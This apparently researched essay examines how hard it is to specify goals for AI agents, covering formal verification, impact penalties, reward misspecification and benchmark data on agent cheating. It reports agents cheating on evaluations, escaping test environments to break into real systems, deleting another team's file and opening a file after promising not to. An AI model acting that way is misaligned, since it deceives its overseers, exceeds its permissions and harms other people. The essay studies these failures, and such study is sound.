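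Language models have learned much of the complexity of human preferences from human writing. But *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) repeats Yudkowsky's point that an AI may know what people want without doing it. So greater capability more reliably reduces the effort of explaining a preference to an agent than the effort of making the agent act on it.

Nobody has to give an agent an open-ended goal. The owner of the company could instead divide the work into tasks with budgets and deadlines. Arbital recommends something similar, an AI that uses only strategies people have approved rather than any strategy they haven't banned. But setting 40 tasks a week at 15 minutes each would take the owner 10 hours, and the agent would no longer pursue opportunities the owner hadn't thought of.

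A narrow goal also does little good if the agent may pursue it by any means. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes tests in which a model has to find a hidden string of characters in a simulated computer system. The institute had accidentally made one test impossible to solve by misconfiguring it. The model wrote a program and ran it on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's own systems. It failed, but Krentsel and colleagues describe agents that, in July 2026, escaped from their closed environment during cybersecurity tests and broke into working computer systems in an attempt to cheat.

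Finding a string of characters is about as narrow as a goal can be. In cases like these, the designer can save effort only by restricting what the agent can do, with software that doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation.

### One formal specification

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposed a stricter approach that could also spread the effort of specification over many tasks. Developers would build a mathematical model of the world and formally specify which effects on the world are acceptable. A verifier would then have to produce a checkable proof that the AI system satisfies the specification within the model.

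Finding proofs has become much easier since then. *CHEATBENCH* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) mentions that systems trained by reinforcement learning have solved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Engineers had already proved properties of real software, including the seL4 operating-system kernel. Writing the specification and the world model now looks harder than finding the proof.

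Krentsel and colleagues explain that a proof can establish that a program meets its written requirements in an assumed environment, but not that the requirements match what people want or that the assumptions hold. For example, a proof that a database survives a crash may assume that the disk saves data when told to, which some disks don't do. An instruction to prioritise VIP traffic may mean different things to a company's network engineers and its billing department. Writing a specification that settled every such case would require predicting how people apply knowledge they have never put into words, and how they change their minds. Krentsel and colleagues compare this to simulating a person.

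Supporters of formal specifications can answer that a safety specification only has to rule out the worst outcomes, which may take much less detail to describe than everything people want.

### Pigeons, cats and catastrophes

*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, by Victoria Krakovna (Vika, 2020), describes a self-driving car with no reason to brake for a pedestrian. In July 2020, several researchers argued about how much detail an impact penalty needs. Stuart Armstrong commented that the example showed an impact penalty needs information about what things mean, because killing a pedestrian is bad and making a pigeon fly off the road is fine. Krakovna replied that penalties based on lost options already make this distinction, since a pedestrian's death removes far more options than a pigeon's flight.

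Koen Holtman doubted that anyone could capture people's values by adjusting a few constants in a formula for lost options. He gave the example of a vehicle that has to drive over one human, some number of pigeons or some number of cats. People have very particular ideas about how these lives compare, and he didn't think the formula could reproduce them.

Alexander Turner answered that impact penalties are meant both to stop a very capable AI from seizing power and to prevent ordinary side effects, such as running over 10 cats instead of 2 pigeons. He expected that a clean solution for power-seeking, if one exists, would need no information about cats or pigeons. Weighing ordinary side effects would eventually need such information, partly because how much each one matters depends on human values and partly because some harms are too far away to affect the agent's options. An agent that breaks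 a vase on the other side of the planet can still do nearly everything it could do before.

Krakovna then clarified that she expected penalties to need some such detail, but thought agents could plausibly learn it by observing how people have arranged the world. Holtman agreed with Turner that stopping power-seeking should take less detail than weighing animals, but disagreed that it would take almost none. Power becomes dangerous when parties with different goals interact, so he wanted a model that includes at least two of them. Turner thought it should be enough for the AI not to gain much power itself.

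If Turner is right, the part of the specification that has to work the first time could be quite short. In his thesis, he offers some support for this by proving that, in a range of situations, most reward functions have optimal policies that keep the agent's options open and avoid deactivation. A penalty on gaining power would therefore target behavior that many different wrong goals have in common. People could specify details like the cats and pigeons later, because they would still be able to correct the agent.

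Yudkowsky asks for even less in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*. He would accept any method that gives a significant chance that some people survive, and he doesn't think trolley problems are an interesting part of the task. He still considers the task extremely hard, so merely shortening the specification would not address his concern.

Excluding only catastrophe also helps much more with narrow tasks than with open-ended ones. An agent that pays invoices needs hardly any new power, so a strict penalty on gaining power barely interferes with its work. But an agent that runs a company well will hire people, build up cash and win customers from competitors, all of which increase its power. The owner wants it to take out a bank loan but not to gain control of the bank, so someone has to decide which kinds or amounts of power the penalty should allow.

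### Do stronger agents exploit more?

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, gave agents flawed reward functions in four simulated environments and varied their capability, for example through network size or training time. More capable agents often scored higher on the flawed reward and lower on the true one. In a traffic simulation that rewarded average speed, larger networks learned to keep cars from merging onto the highway, so the cars already on it could drive faster while others waited. In some cases, the true reward fell suddenly once agents passed a certain level of capability.

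These agents were tiny by today's standards. Phan and colleagues tested current agents on assignments that are hard to do honestly, such as designing a protein to impress a manager, and planted clues that led to a way of cheating. They also ran two older models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 69 of the same assignments. The older models found fewer of the clues and acted on a smaller share of those they found, so better search explains only part of why the newer models cheated more.

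In AISI's cybersecurity tests, every model tried to cheat at least some of the time, but more capable models didn't do so consistently more or less often. AISI concludes that how developers train a model matters a great deal.

The differences between current models support this. The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a range of 0.8% to 62.8%, and *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026), a Ukrainian news article, gives some of the figures in between. Three of these models also took Phan and colleagues' test.

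| Model | Gray Swan | Phan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | – |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | – |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 75% |

GPT-6.2 Astra is among the strongest models available, and it would not be at the top of this table if capability alone determined how often agents cheat. So cheating doesn't have to rise with capability, though it sometimes has.

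Measured cheating rates depend heavily on the test. In Phan and colleagues' experiments, Muse Spark 1.3's cheating rate rose from 41.6% to 96.6% when they replaced the software that connects the model to its tools. Changing one sentence in a chess assignment made cheating much rarer.

### Cheating and side effects

An agent can cheat without causing a side effect. In the protein task, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's designs and then immediately opened the file. This was dishonest, but it didn't change the file. Faisal describes a Gray Swan scenario in which an agent had to free up space shared by several teams and deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. That is a side effect in the ordinary sense, and Gray Swan counts it as cheating too. Because a model's overall cheating rate includes both kinds of behavior, a designer can't tell from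 it how much damage to expect.

Users complain mostly about agent behavior other than reward hacking. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents, which a language model sorted into overlapping categories. Overeagerness appears in 43.4% of the reports, destructive actions in 17.2% and reward hacking in 6.0%. Nobody has verified the reports, and people are more likely to notice a missing folder than a cheat that produced a plausible result. Even so, eliminating reward hacking would probably leave most of these complaints unresolved.

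The rates also don't measure how bad the harm is. AISI warns that the consequences could grow even if the rate stays the same, because more capable models may find methods that do more damage and are harder to detect. For example, a hypothetical agent that cheats in 10% of runs and does $10 of damage each time causes an average of $1 of damage per run. A stronger agent that cheats in 1% of runs but does $10,000 of damage each time causes an average of $100 per run.

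Cheating rates are better evidence about how much a designer has to spell out. Phan and colleagues mostly left the ban on cheating unstated, because in practice nobody lists every dishonest way to do a job and an interviewer shouldn't need to. Adding a reminder such as "Don't cheat!" often reduced cheating substantially but didn't reliably prevent it, and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more after a reminder to do its own work. Reminders take little work to write if one covers every kind of cheating, but a lot if the designer has to name each kind. Efroni (2026) sets out to distinguish these cases in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* by varying how much the instructions reveal about the available exploit.

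Most of these tests involve one agent at a time, but a company run by AI would probably use many. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat that had passed the check. Most also copied a cheat labelled as rejected. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. If one agent finds a gap in a designer's list, the others may be able to exploit it without searching for it themselves.

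### What training rewards

Paul Christiano, who led the work on learning from comparisons of video clips, was sceptical about the heroin story in a comment on Arbital's article. He agreed that a system that maximises a goal and excludes bad solutions with improvised penalties "looks totally doomed", so he thought it unlikely that anyone would build one. He expected sensible developers to avoid explicit goals altogether. Yudkowsky suspected that a system designed to earn people's approval would also end up searching for extremes.

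In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano argued that machine learning is better at achieving what people can measure than what they actually want. For example, it is easier to train a system to reduce the number of reported crimes than to prevent crime. This is a danger even when nobody writes down an explicit goal. If developers reward a model for high marks from graders, the model may learn to exploit the graders instead of helping anyone.

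A sceptic can point out that OpenAI and Anthropic, at the top of Gray Swan's table, have reduced cheating to a few percent or less in that test without listing every possible cheat. Some of their models are among the most capable in the world. Maier and colleagues also cite two papers that dispute whether instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to seek power, is inevitable. And an owner who asks one of these models to run a company is giving it a request rather than a formula to maximise. The model will probably interpret the request much as a human manager would, and the owner can correct it every day.

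How reassuring this is depends on what the models learned when developers trained them not to cheat. They may have learned to do honest work, or they may have learned to avoid only the cheats that developers can detect, in which case the training was one more patch. In AISI's tests, when models that had tried to cheat were asked about it, they called it wrong less than half the time. A low score, according to Phan and colleagues, shows only that an agent didn't take the opportunities they had planted, and in a real company nobody knows beforehand where the opportunities are.
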